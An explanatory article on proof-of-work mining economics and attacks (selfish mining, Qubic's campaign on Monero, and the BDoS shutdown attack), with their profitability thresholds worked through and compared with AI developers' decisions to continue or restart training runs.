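# Mining Attack Thresholds and the Retraining Decisions of Competing AI Developers

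## Mining, training runs and the decision they share

Bitcoin and similar digital currencies use proof-of-work mining to keep a common record of payments without a bank. Computers compete to add the next batch of payments to the record, and the owner of the winning machine collects newly created coins. The others get nothing for the electricity they bought to compete for that batch. Training a large AI model is also a contest that uses computing power, and the value of finishing a model depends a good deal on what competitors have already finished. For mining, researchers have derived exact conditions under which a participant who learns of a rival's lead does better to switch off. A developer who suspects that a competitor has a better model it hasn't released faces a similar decision with much worse information.

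### How miners make blocks

Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, a short paper of 2008 signed with a pseudonym, laid out the design. Miners gather waiting payments into blocks and link the blocks into a chain, the blockchain. Every block has an 80-byte block header, which contains a summary of the payments, a reference to the previous block, and a number that the miner can change at will (the nonce). The miner runs the header through a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random and that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the result falls below a target, the block is finished. If it doesn't, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Wijewardhana, Vidanagamachchi and Arachchilage (2024), in *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains*, write the condition as

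H(n, p, m) < D,

where n is the nonce, p the hash of the previous block, m the summary of the payments and D the target.

A lower target takes more tries to meet. *Block Chain*, a page of Bitcoin's developer guide, gives a simplified example in which the target is halfway up the range of possible hashes, so one try in two succeeds on average. Real targets are far lower. *bitcoin mining difficulty* (Cook, 2026) puts the whole network at about 10²¹ hashes per second in February 2026, or about 6 × 10²³ tries per block at one block every ten minutes. Anyone can check the winning answer with a single hash, which is why a header counts as proof of work. The proof requires only the 80-byte header, so a miner can publish the header to prove that a block exists while keeping the block's contents private.

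A miner's hash power, or share, is its fraction of all the computing power used for mining, and its chance of finding the next block equals that fraction. A miner with a tenth of the hash power can expect to find about 14 of the 144 blocks in a day. A miner that has searched for ten minutes without success is no closer to finding a block than when it started. Because a small miner might wait years to find one block, most miners join pools, which combine their hash power and divide the rewards. The theory usually treats a pool as one miner.

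The block reward consists of new coins plus the fees attached to the payments in the block. A miner gets it only if the block stays in the chain, and not every valid block does.

Suppose that the chain is 100 blocks long, and that Ann and Ben, on different continents, each finish a valid block 101 within a second or two of each other. The chain now has a fork. Under Nakamoto's longest-chain rule, miners work on the longest chain they know of. In a tie they work on the block that reached them first, and keep the other branch in case it grows. Say that Ann's block was first to reach miners with 60 percent of the hash power, and Ben's was first to reach the other 40. The next block will then land on Ann's branch with a probability of 60 percent. Chen, who heard from Ann first, finds block 102 and publishes it. Ann's branch is now the longer one, so Ben's supporters drop his block and switch.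 Ben did as much work as Ann and broke no rule, but his block is stale, which is the usual word for a discarded block, and his reward is gone. (Bitcoin miners can't spend a reward for at least 100 blocks, for just this reason.)

Accidental forks are fairly rare, because a block takes ten minutes to find on average and only seconds to spread. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) cites about one fork in every 60 blocks. The paper is about selfish mining, in which a miner creates forks on purpose by withholding finished blocks and releasing them so that other miners' blocks go stale.

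### The difficulty adjustment

When more machines join, blocks come faster, and the difficulty adjustment corrects for this. Every 2,016 blocks, the software compares the time those blocks took with the two-week target and scales the difficulty in proportion, by at most a factor of four in either direction. Difficulty fell by 9.13 percent on 14 November 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). It rose by 7.61 percent less than two weeks later, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) put the resulting loss of expected revenue for a miner with unchanged equipment at 7.08 percent. Each block takes 7.61 percent more tries after the rise, so the same machine finds about 93 percent as many blocks.

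The timing of the adjustment matters when miners leave. If half the hash power switches off just after an adjustment, blocks take twenty minutes on average, and the difficulty halves only after the next 2,016 blocks, which take four weeks. Until then, the remaining miners earn the same as before, because a machine's odds on each try depend on the target, not on how many others are trying, so one miner's exit doesn't immediately help the others. If every miner stopped, the difficulty would never adjust, because an adjustment requires new blocks.

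### Honest miners and rational miners

An honest miner follows the protocol. According to Deshe's *Selfish Mining in Bitcoin*, a chapter of an online textbook, this means mining on the chain that the rule selects and passing on every valid block immediately. A rational miner pursues its own gain, which may or may not lead to the same behaviour.

The mining literature uses "rational" both for miners who maximise revenue and for miners who maximise profit. Eyal and Sirer's rational miner maximises revenue and may break the protocol to do so. *BDoS* (Mirkin, Klages-Mundt and colleagues, 2019) studies miners who follow the protocol but maximise profit, which is revenue minus cost, and who can either mine or stop. As Deshe notes, the analysis of selfish mining leaves out the miner's expenses and treats income as pure profit, so it can't represent a miner who switches off to save money. Whether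 to keep paying for a training run is a decision about cost, so the profit-maximising miner is the relevant comparison.

The condition for mining at all, in the absence of any attack, takes a few lines. Take a miner with a share i of the hash power. If the network produces λ blocks per second and each pays K dollars, the miner's expected revenue is iλK per second. Its running cost is ic per second, where c is what the entire network's hash power would cost to run at this miner's rates. Mirkin and colleagues divide the first by the second to get the return per dollar:

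ω = iλK / ic = λK / c.

The share cancels. Two miners with the same machines and the same electricity price have the same return per dollar, however much they differ in size. A rational miner mines if ω is above 1 and stops if it is below 1. (An altruist, who mines at any price to keep the currency alive, fits the same formula with an electricity cost of zero.)

Both cases occurred in early December 2026, when mining revenue per unit of computing power had dropped to a record low. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, compared two machines from one manufacturer, with electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The newer machine would earn $5.14 a day and use $4.37 of electricity, while the older one would earn $2.28 and use $3.31. The return per dollar spent on electricity is therefore about 1.18 for the newer machine and 0.69 for the older one,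 so a rational owner runs only the newer one. The true returns are somewhat lower because Belov's figures leave out pool fees, extra cooling and repairs.

They also leave out the purchase price of the machines, which is correct for this purpose because the owner has already paid it and it doesn't affect whether running a machine is worthwhile. Mirkin and colleagues drop such sunk costs from their comparison for the same reason. This makes some headlines about mining losses hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reported that total expenses exceeded revenue at most of the publicly traded miners in one data provider's sample, and that operators were scaling back their machines. But those totals include overheads and financing. A company can be losing money by that measure while many of its machines still earn more than their electricity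 costs, and it should keep those machines on.

Miners do stop when mining is unprofitable, but according to Deshe, nobody has observed selfish mining in practice. Mirkin and colleagues predict from their model that miners would also stop if they saw proof of a rival's hidden block, which is the idea behind the shutdown attack.

### The retraining decision

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. It starts with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. The run processes a huge body of text, images or practice tasks, changing the numbers slightly at each step so that the model's output scores better on some measure. A large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, during which they can't be used for anything else. It also uses electricity and the time of scarce staff. Developers save copies of the model along the way, so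 they can pause a run or return to an earlier point in it.

The retraining decision is a developer's choice, during a training run, to continue the run, stop it, or restart with a changed design. A restart keeps whatever the new design can reuse, perhaps the data and some of the code, and gives up the rest.

In an invented example, a developer has spent $300 million on a training run and needs another $100 million to finish it. The finished model should be worth $150 million. The project would lose $250 million overall, but the first $300 million is gone either way, and the remaining money returns $1.50 per dollar. If the only choices are to continue or stop, the developer should continue, for the same reason a miner keeps the newer machine running.

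The developer could also restart with a changed design, which would cost $200 million from here and produce a model worth $280 million. Restarting returns $1.40 per dollar, less than the $1.50 from finishing the old run, but it leaves the developer $80 million better off rather than $50 million. So when restarting is an option, choosing by return per dollar can be a mistake, unless money or chips are so scarce that each dollar has to go where it earns most. This problem mostly doesn't arise in mining theory. Mirkin and colleagues analyse a miner who can switch the same machines to a second currency, but the machines cost the same per second on either one, so the option with the higher return per dollar also has the higher profit. A restarted training run will seldom cost the same as finishing the old one.

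The word "honest" doesn't fit AI developers well either. Under Bitcoin's protocol, miners are supposed to publish a block as soon as they find it. No protocol obliges a company to release a finished model, so a developer that holds one back for testing or for its own use breaks no rule. Deshe thinks "attack" is a bit of a misnomer even for selfish mining, because the miner is only responding to incentives the protocol's designer set up. The word fits AI developers even less well, and "withholding" is better read as a plain description of keeping a finished block or model private for a time.

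A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a participant best whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. A posterior is the probability someone gives to a claim after seeing the evidence, and q is the posterior that a rival holds a hidden lead. A miner who has checked a valid block header can set q to 1, but a developer who has heard a rumour about a competitor's new model has to act on a value between 0 and 1.

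### Two thresholds and one question

Results about mining attacks give two kinds of threshold. The attacker's share threshold is the smallest share of hash power at which an attack is profitable or succeeds. The borderline return applies to a miner targeted by a shutdown attack, and is the return per dollar below which that miner does better to stop mining.

Mirkin and colleagues' best-known figure is that an attacker with 21 percent of the hash power could have stopped every rational Bitcoin miner. People tend to quote it without the return on mining that it depends on. The figure is for 13 March 2020, when by their estimate a miner got back $1.47 for each dollar of electricity, at four cents per kilowatt-hour. With electricity at five cents, the share an attacker needed dropped as low as 7.7 percent, because the higher price left miners closer to the point at which they would give up anyway.

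The same caution applies to AI. Whether a smaller rival should abandon its current training run depends on the remaining cost of the run and the value of the result, as well as on the leader's share of the world's AI computing power. A rival with cheap electricity and loyal customers may sensibly continue against a leader that would drive another developer out.

No paper has turned up that applies a miner's stopping rule to a developer's decision to stop or restart a training run, so this comparison draws on the separate literatures on mining and AI competition. The miner's rule depends on the running cost, the size of the prize, and the odds that finished work will be wasted. A miner can get the running cost from a power bill and the value of the prize from a currency exchange, and a rival's published block header resolves much of the uncertainty about wasted work. A developer knows roughly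 what the rest of a run will cost but has to guess the size of the prize and the odds of waste, because both depend on what competitors have and aren't showing.

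## When withholding blocks pays

Selfish mining wastes the other miners' work, because they keep competing for a place in the chain that a hidden block may already have filled. It also puts the attacker's reward at risk, because someone else may publish a competing block in the meantime. Eyal and Sirer calculated when the gain outweighs the risk, based on the attacker's share a of the hash power and its rushing ability γ, the expected fraction of the other miners, by hash power, who adopt the attacker's block when two blocks compete.

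### The strategy, state by state

In their strategy, the attacker's moves depend on how far its hidden branch is ahead of the public chain.

With no lead, the attacker mines on the public chain like everyone else. If another miner finds the next block, the attacker accepts it and still has no lead. If the attacker finds the next block, it withholds that block, starts mining the one after it, and has a lead of one.

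A lead of one is the only risky position. With probability a, the attacker finds a second block and its lead grows to two. Otherwise, another miner publishes a competing block and the attacker immediately publishes its hidden one, leaving two public branches tied at one block each.

The next block settles the tie. The attacker works on its own branch, and so does a fraction γ of the other miners, because the attacker's block reached them first. With probability a, the attacker finds the next block, publishes it and collects two rewards. With probability γ(1 − a), another miner extends the attacker's block, and the attacker and that miner each get one reward. With probability (1 − γ)(1 − a), another miner extends the rival block, and the attacker gets nothing.

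Once the attacker leads by two blocks, it can't lose. When another miner finds a block, the attacker publishes both of its hidden ones, and everybody switches to its longer branch. With a lead of three or more, it can wait, releasing one block for each block the others find. Either way, the others' blocks are wasted. If the attacker has less than half the hash power, the public chain will eventually come within one block of its branch. The attacker then publishes the rest of the branch and collects the rewards for all of it.

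### The revenue formula and the share threshold

Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the long-run fractions of time that the attacker spends with a lead of zero, one, two and so on, and let p₀′ be the fraction spent in ties. The attacker can reach a lead of one only by finding a block when it has no lead, and it can reach a tie only from a lead of one. Over a long stretch, its lead also has to rise past any given level as often as it falls back. So

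p₁ = a p₀,  p₀′ = (1 − a) p₁,  p₂ = [a / (1 − a)] p₁,

and each longer lead is a/(1 − a) times as common as the lead one block shorter. Since the fractions add up to 1, p₀ = (1 − 2a) / (1 − 4a² + 2a³).

Counting the rewards from each state gives, per block that anyone finds,

attacker: 2a p₀′ + γ(1 − a) p₀′ + 2(1 − a) p₂ + (1 − a)(p₃ + p₄ + …)

others: γ(1 − a) p₀′ + 2(1 − γ)(1 − a) p₀′ + (1 − a) p₀.

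Eyal and Sirer divide the attacker's rewards by the total to get its share of all rewards:

R = [a(1 − a)²(4a + γ(1 − 2a)) − a³] / [1 − a(1 + (2 − a)a)].

They checked the formula against a simulation of 1,000 equal miners, and the two agreed.

The table works through an example in which the attacker has 30 percent of the hash power and γ = 1/2. It covers 100 blocks found by all miners combined and lists each reward under the state in which its outcome is determined.

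| Attacker's position | Share of time | Attacker's rewards | Others' rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 57.6% | 0 | 40.3 |
| Lead of one | 17.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Tie | 12.1% | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Lead of two | 7.4% | 10.4 | 0 |
| Lead of three or more | 5.6% | 3.9 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 25.8 | 53.1 |

Only about 79 of the 100 blocks earn anything. The attacker found 30 and earns rewards for 25.8, so it wastes 14 percent of its work. The others found 70 and earn rewards for 53.1, so they waste 24 percent of theirs. The attacker therefore gets 32.7 percent of the rewards with 30 percent of the hash power. The last column is a tenth off because of rounding.

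With 20 percent of the hash power, the same strategy reduces the attacker's share of the rewards to 18.2 percent, because the attacker loses 22 percent of its blocks while the others lose only 13 percent. A smaller miner that finds one block is less likely to find the next, so more of its withheld blocks end in ties, and it loses more of those ties.

The share threshold lies where both sides lose the same proportion of their blocks, which means R = a. Setting R > a in the formula, dividing by a and collecting terms leaves

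(1 − a)²(4a + γ(1 − 2a)) > (1 − a)²(1 + a).

The squared factor cancels, and the rest rearranges to

a > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

An attacker that loses every race to spread its block (γ = 0) needs a third of the hash power to profit from withholding blocks. At γ = 1/2 it needs a quarter. At γ = 1 an attacker of any size profits, because every other miner works on the attacker's block in a tie, so the attacker never loses a tie.

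Eyal and Sirer thought that γ could get close to 1 in Bitcoin in 2013. An attacker could fill the network with cheap machines that do no mining, but listen for new blocks and pass on the attacker's block instead of the competing one. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would hold γ at 1/2 and the threshold at a quarter.

They also expected a successful selfish pool to grow. Above the threshold, each member earns more as the pool gets bigger, so rational miners should join until it holds a majority. Pools with more than a quarter of the hash power already existed when they wrote, and some had at times held more than a third. The predicted growth has not happened in Bitcoin since, perhaps partly because the strategy loses money at first.

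### Why the profit waits for the difficulty adjustment

The 32.7 percent in the example is the attacker's share of the rewards, and its income can fall even as that share rises. Until difficulty changes, the miners together still find one block every ten minutes on average. For every 100 blocks they find, the attacker collects rewards for 25.8, compared with the 30 it would have collected by mining honestly. Its electricity bill is the same, because its machines run at full speed whether or not it publishes the blocks they find.

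Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On Profitability of Selfish Mining*, proved that no withholding strategy earns more per unit of time than honest mining while difficulty stays fixed. The rigorous proof takes some probability theory, but the idea is simple. A miner's hash power and the difficulty determine how fast it finds blocks, and the timing of their release doesn't change that rate. No miner can earn rewards for more blocks than it finds, and an honest miner earns rewards for all of its blocks except those lost to accidental forks.

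But the software adjusts difficulty by timing only the blocks that end up in the chain, not the stale ones. When 21 percent of blocks are stale, 2,016 blocks take about 17.8 days to accumulate instead of 14. The adjustment then lowers the difficulty by 21 percent, just as it would if a fifth of the machines had switched off. Miners now find about 127 blocks in the time that 100 used to take. About 100 of those survive, and the attacker owns 32.7 of them. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco therefore call selfish mining an attack on the difficulty adjustment. It pays because the rule keeps the average rate of rewards fixed however much work is wasted. AI developers have no rule that does this for their rewards.

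The newer machine in Belov's comparison earned about $1.18 per dollar of electricity. This 30 percent attacker would earn about $1.01 per dollar with the same machine in the first period and $1.29 after the adjustment. Over the first period, the attacker earns about 108 fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly. It then earns about 54 more than honest mining would in each later period, so it makes up the shortfall by the end of the third period, about 46 days after it started.

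Nearer the threshold, the wait is much longer. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners*, calculated it for attackers who follow Eyal and Sirer's strategy with γ = 1/2. A lone attacker with 25.5 percent of the hash power needs 26 adjustment periods, or 364 days. Two attackers with 22 percent each who don't cooperate need 51 periods, or 714 days, but with 33 percent each they need only five, or 70 days. If both grow larger, the wait gets longer again because each is then competing mostly with the other.

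The 714-day case looks especially fragile. Each attacker eventually earns 22.17 percent of the rewards with 22 percent of the hash power, an advantage of less than one percent, and has to keep that share of the hash power steady for two years to come out ahead. If both attackers' shares fell to 21 percent, the advantage would disappear.

### Better strategies

An attacker facing honest miners can do better than Eyal and Sirer's strategy. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) models the attacker's choices as a decision problem. After each new block, the attacker can accept the public chain, publish a longer branch that replaces it, publish a branch of equal length to force a tie, or wait. The paper's algorithm finds the best choice, to within a small error, for each combination of branch lengths.

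The best strategies differ from Eyal and Sirer's mainly in that the attacker abandons its branch later. An attacker with about a third of the hash power and γ = 0, holding one block against two public ones, should keep mining on its own branch unless the public branch reaches three blocks. Attackers with a higher γ should also force ties more often, including with longer branches.

The improvement is small. With a third of the hash power and γ = 0, the attacker's share of rewards rises from 33.3 to 33.7 percent. With 47.5 percent of the hash power, it rises from 78.3 to 80.2 percent. Sapirshtein and colleagues also show that no strategy can earn more than a/(1 − a) of the rewards, because each of the attacker's blocks can displace at most one block mined by someone else.

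Their best-known figure, a threshold of 23.21 percent, applies to Eyal and Sirer's proposed remedy, in which miners choose randomly between tied branches. The remedy was meant to guarantee a threshold of 25 percent. Under the original rule, miners stay with the branch they saw first, so an attacker needs a block ready when a rival block appears. With random choice, an attacker that catches up later still wins over half the miners. The remedy therefore limits well-connected attackers but gives poorly connected ones chances they didn't have before.

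Sapirshtein and colleagues also prove that when blocks take time to travel, the threshold drops to zero, so a miner of any size can gain from some departure from the protocol. The practical importance of this is doubtful, because the miner in their proof departs from the protocol only after falling one block behind in a long accidental fork. For a miner with 10 percent of the mining power, their bound gives a fork of about ten blocks in which the miner itself found all nine on its side, and almost no miner will ever be in that position.

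### Several attackers at once

When several miners withhold blocks independently, each needs less hash power to profit from it. Bai and colleagues put the threshold for two equal attackers at 21.48 percent each if neither hides more than four blocks, and at 20.6 percent each if they can hide up to thirty. Four attackers need 15.5 percent each, and eight need 10 or 11 percent each. The threshold falls mainly because fewer honest miners remain to win races against the attackers.

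A rival's attack doesn't always help. As one attacker's share grows from zero, the threshold for the other falls at first and then rises, because a large attacker with a long hidden branch wastes the smaller attacker's blocks along with everyone else's. (A miner can't see such a branch, so it has to guess at its rivals' hidden blocks when it plans its own moves.)

*Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* (Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to seven attackers, again at γ = 1/2, and gets results close to the earlier ones. It also simulates Strongchain, a design in which headers that miss the full target but still prove a good deal of work add to a branch's weight and earn a small reward. This makes it harder for a hidden branch to override honest work.

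| Equal attackers | Threshold for each, Bitcoin's rules | Attackers' combined share | Threshold for each, Strongchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| 3 | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| 5 | 14% | 70% | 17% |
| 7 | 11% | 77% | 13% |

Seven attackers can each profit with 11 percent of the hash power, but only when 77 percent of all hash power is already withholding blocks. Eyal and Sirer's formula gives a lone miner who withholds blocks with 11 percent about 8.2 percent of the rewards at γ = 1/2. The threshold for the first attacker is still a quarter of the hash power. Strongchain's protection is large against two attackers but nearly gone against seven.

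Withholding on this scale would also be hard to miss. Bai and colleagues found that two attackers with 22 percent each would make nearly a third of the honest miners' blocks go stale, far more than accidental forks do. Everyone would see that somebody was attacking, although, as Eyal and Sirer point out, an attacker can easily hide its identity by publishing from many addresses.

### Transaction fees

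All these thresholds rest on the assumption that every block is worth the same. In practice a block's value varies with its fees, and an attacker can exploit this by hiding only low-value blocks. *Selfish Mining Under General Stochastic Rewards* (Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg, 2025) analyses this kind of strategy. The attacker sets a cutoff value. If it has no lead and finds a block worth more than the cutoff, it publishes the block at once and collects the reward. If the block is worth less, the attacker hides it and continues as in ordinary selfish mining. Fees build up while miners search, so a block found soon after the last one contains few fees, and the attacker risks little by hiding it.

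The model includes three sources of reward: the fixed payment of new coins, fees that build up steadily, and an occasional windfall. At γ = 0, the threshold is 33 percent with the fixed payment alone, 26 percent with steady fees added, and 18 percent with windfalls as well. At γ = 1/2, the same additions lower it from 25 percent to 18 percent and then to 9 percent.

But those numbers assume that the three sources are about equal in size, which is usually far from true for Bitcoin. In an example from Bahrani and colleagues, fees jumped from 0.138 bitcoin in one block to 9.515 in the next when a new service called Babylon opened on Bitcoin on 22 August 2024. The fixed payment was 3.125 bitcoin, so fees in the block before the jump were about 4 percent of it. The rush lasted seven blocks. The thresholds without fees are therefore probably the better guide for an ordinary Bitcoin block, though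 fees will matter more as the fixed payment keeps halving every four years.

Fees also give other miners a reason to help an attacker. *SoK*, a 2025 survey by Finkbeiner, Najd and colleagues, considers miners who publish their own blocks honestly but, when two branches tie, pick the one from which they expect more future fees. If a quarter of the miners behave this way, the threshold for Eyal and Sirer's strategy drops from 33 to 26.5 percent. Of the 21 earlier works on the attack that the survey reviewed, three included fees and seven had several attackers, but none had both. Finkbeiner and colleagues ran the first simulations that combine the two, with fees as the only reward.

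### Qubic's campaign on Monero

Deshe's remark that nobody has observed selfish mining in practice no longer holds outside Bitcoin. In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its members' computers to outside tasks, used them to mine Monero, a smaller currency designed for privacy. Qubic announced a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reconstructs what happened.

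Lee and Kim first had to find out which blocks were Qubic's. Monero blocks don't name the pool that mined them, and rewards go to one-time addresses that outsiders can't link to an owner. They ran their own Monero node, queried other nodes for stale blocks, and checked every five seconds which block Qubic was telling its miners to extend. They also noticed that Qubic's blocks had a recognisable pattern in a field that miners can fill as they like, and used it to label 13,000 blocks. Two members of the Monero community had collected a separate set by watching Qubic's network traffic, and 12,989 of the 13,000 appeared in it. Qubic's view keys, which reveal the rewards paid to an address and which Qubic published after each week of the campaign, provided a further check.

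The final count was 13,782 Qubic blocks out of 58,944, stale ones included, or 23.38 percent. Lee and Kim use this figure to estimate Qubic's average share of hash power. In a few individual hours the share approached or passed 50 percent, but it never reached 51 percent over a full day or week, so Qubic had no lasting majority. It still caused more blocks to go stale and lengthened forks, which had almost always been one block long.

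Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which Qubic appeared to be withholding blocks. Its share averaged 28.33 percent in those periods, and its rushing ability (γ) was close to zero because its blocks tended to reach other miners after the competing ones. At γ = 0 the threshold is a third, so Qubic should have lost by withholding. It got 25.75 percent of the rewards, which was less than its share but more than the 24.6 percent that Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts for a miner in that position.

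The separate periods fit the theory less well. In five of them Qubic's share was above a third, where withholding should have paid even at γ = 0. Qubic gained from withholding in two of the five, broke even in one and lost in two. The periods were short, so luck affected the results, and so did mistakes. In one period Qubic lost all 14 of the ties that Lee and Kim could observe. It also repeatedly mined two blocks on the same parent, and so competed with itself. Lee and Kim suspect that it failed to coordinate its miners. Its rule for releasing blocks also seems to have changed over time. In the longest period it often published while still two blocks ahead, which avoids ties but gives up some of the gain.

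Monero was a good place to look for the delayed profit because it adjusts difficulty frequently, using a moving window of recent blocks. An attacker can withhold blocks, let the difficulty fall, and then mine honestly at the lower difficulty. Lee and Kim estimated what the difficulty would have been without the withholding and found that Qubic gained about 462 blocks this way between its ten periods. Even with that gain, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks over the periods and the gaps that followed them, 4.0 percent fewer than the roughly 11,505 expected from honest mining at the same share.

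Qubic sold the Monero it mined to buy back its own token, and it may have been seeking publicity worth more than the blocks it lost. An attacker can also hope to profit from damage to the currency it attacks, but Monero's price fell by only 1.0 percent between 1 August and 17 October, while the price of Qubic's token fell by 43.2 percent.

In Eyal and Sirer's model, the other miners learn of a hidden block only when the attacker releases it. Qubic couldn't hide its blocks as completely, because it had to send work to a large, open network of miners and collect their solutions. Members of the Monero community connected to that network, recorded the jobs and solutions, and matched them up. When they had all the data they needed, they rebuilt the hidden block and tried to publish it before Qubic did.

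Qubic responded by encrypting the solutions. Its first scheme was weak, and the observers reported recovering the key, so Qubic switched methods, changed keys regularly and rerouted its messages, making its network more centralised. Finally, it began leaving some payments out of the jobs it sent to its miners and adding them only on publication, so the observers could no longer rebuild a complete block in time to publish it first. Lee and Kim couldn't establish whether the early releases had changed the outcome of any race, since Monero had no mechanism for coordinating a response to them. The countermeasures make the later part of the campaign harder to interpret, because a change in when Qubic released its blocks could reflect a new strategy or an attempt to avoid being watched.

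## When a rational miner stops mining

In a shutdown attack, the attacker wants every miner to know that a hidden block exists, whereas Qubic worked to keep outsiders from seeing its hidden blocks. Mirkin and colleagues call their version Blockchain Denial of Service (BDoS). It aims to halt a currency rather than earn more from it, so the motive must come from outside mining. The attacker might be a government that sees the currency as a threat to its own money, a speculator who has bet on a fall in the price, or a backer of a competing currency.

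### The attack in three states

The attacker starts by mining on the latest public block. When it finds a block, it publishes only the header and switches off its machines. The other miners can't safely build on this block, because they can't check the payments in it. If one of them continues on the public chain and finds a block, the attacker immediately releases its own block in full, and the two blocks compete as they do in selfish mining. If the other miners all stop instead, no new blocks are added, and the attacker can leave its own machines off.

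In state 0 of the model, there is no hidden block and everyone mines. The attacker's header moves the system to state 1. A competing block moves it to state 2, a race in which everyone mines again. The next block settles the race and returns the system to state 0.

In state 1, a rational miner either keeps mining or stops until the system leaves that state. In the other two states, a miner with a return per dollar above 1 always does better to mine. The miner can decide as soon as it sees the header, and it has no reason to reconsider later, because time spent searching without success brings nobody closer to finding a block. This assumes that nobody else is secretly withholding blocks. If somebody might be, a long period without an announced block is evidence of another hidden block.

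Let m be the hash power at work on the public chain during state 1. The fractions of time that the system spends in the three states are

p₀ = m / (a + m + am),  p₁ = a / (a + m + am),  p₂ = am / (a + m + am).

Suppose the attacker has 20 percent of the hash power, the deciding miner has 10 percent, and every other miner stops in state 1. If the deciding miner continues, m = 0.1. On average, the attacker takes 50 minutes to find a block, the deciding miner then takes 100 minutes to find a competing one, and the race takes another 10 minutes. The system is therefore in state 1 for 100 of every 160 minutes, or 62.5 percent of the time. If the deciding miner also stops, m = 0 and the system stays in state 1 permanently.

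### The borderline return

A block found in state 1 survives the race with probability (1 − γ)(1 − a), which is the fraction of all hash power that works on it. With K for the block reward, λ for the normal rate of blocks and c for the running cost, as before, the miner's profit per second for each unit of its hash power is

mining through: [p₀ + p₂ + (1 − γ)(1 − a)p₁] λK − c

stopping: (p₀ + p₂)(λK − c).

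The fractions differ between the two lines, because the miner's choice changes m. If all the others have stopped, a miner who also stops earns nothing and pays nothing. The borderline return is then simply the return per dollar at which mining through the attack breaks even:

borderline = (a + i + ai) / (i + ai + (1 − γ)a(1 − a)).

A miner with a lower return than this should stop. It should stop whatever the others do, because others who keep mining only strengthen its reason to stop, so stopping is a dominant strategy. If every rational miner is below its own borderline, the attacker shuts down the whole system. (The general condition in the main text of the paper has p₁ in one place where p₀ belongs. The appendix prints it correctly.)

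We can check the example by counting blocks. In each 160-minute cycle, the miner with 10 percent of the hash power finds 1.6 blocks on average. It finds 0.6 in states 0 and 2, where the rewards are safe, and exactly one in state 1, where the attacker contests it.

| Rushing ability (γ) | Chance that the contested block survives | Rewards per cycle | Borderline return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.4 | 1.14 |
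| 1/2 | 40% | 1.0 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.6 | 2.67 |

At γ = 1/2, the miner pays for 1.6 blocks' worth of electricity and collects one reward, so it needs a normal return of $1.60 per dollar spent on electricity to break even.

### Rushing ability and size

Rushing ability matters so much because, once the others have stopped, the lone miner finds 62.5 percent of its blocks in state 1, where they enter a race, and γ largely determines how many of those it keeps. Even an attacker with γ = 0 does some damage, because it mines on its own block with 20 percent of the hash power during a race.

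No attacker can reach the limit in the last row of the table. The miner who found the competing block will always support it, so at least 10 percent of the hash power stays with that block. With these shares, γ can't exceed 0.875, which gives a borderline of 2.29. Mirkin and colleagues mostly use γ = 1/2. They consider this conservative because an attacker could take over one of the fast relay networks that carry blocks between miners.

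A larger miner is harder to stop. The following borderlines are for an attacker with 20 percent of the hash power.

| Miner's share | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 2.30 | 4.08 |
| 5% | 1.18 | 1.86 | 2.60 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.38 | 1.57 |

A very small miner can ignore its own effect on the system. While the header is out, each dollar it spends on electricity earns ω(1 − γ)(1 − a) dollars on average, and it should stop mining if that is less than a dollar. At γ = 1/2, it breaks even at ω = 2.5. A larger miner has a second reason to continue. Any block it finds, even one that loses the race, ends the standstill and restores normal mining, where the miner can expect a substantial share of the rewards. It therefore accepts a lower expected return in state 1 to get back to state 0 sooner.

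Mirkin and colleagues later write that the borderline rises with a miner's hash power. This must be a slip, because the borderline falls with hash power in their formula, and small miners stop first in the simulation that the same passage introduces.

### Why the header has to be genuine

If announcements needed no proof, anyone who wanted to discourage competitors could claim a hidden block every ten minutes, and miners would soon disregard such claims. A valid header can't be faked, because producing one takes as much work as mining the block itself. An attacker also can't reuse an old header, because each one refers to the previous block. The header makes the attacker's threat believable too, since it shows that the attacker has already done the work and can release the block without doing more.

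Getting the header to the miners takes a little effort, because Bitcoin's software doesn't pass on a header until it has checked the whole block. The attacker could connect directly to the large miners, or announce the attack and post each header on a web page for them to check.

The attacker can also prove that it has a block without revealing the header. One method uses a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions. The attacker locks a large deposit in the contract and posts a commitment, a code computed from the header that hides it and can't be changed later. If the attacker hasn't produced a matching header by a date far in the future, the contract divides the deposit among the miners. The deposit has to be much larger than the cost of mining a block in the meantime, or the attacker might bluff and accept the loss. Another method is a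 zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that the header exists without revealing anything else about it. Mirkin and colleagues only sketch these methods, but either would make the attacker's block hard to recognise when it appears in a race.

### Why ignoring the header doesn't help

A miner can't defeat the attack by refusing to look at the header. The attacker releases its block whenever a competing one appears, whether or not the competitor knew about the header, so a miner who doesn't look still mines through state 1 at worse odds, without knowing it.

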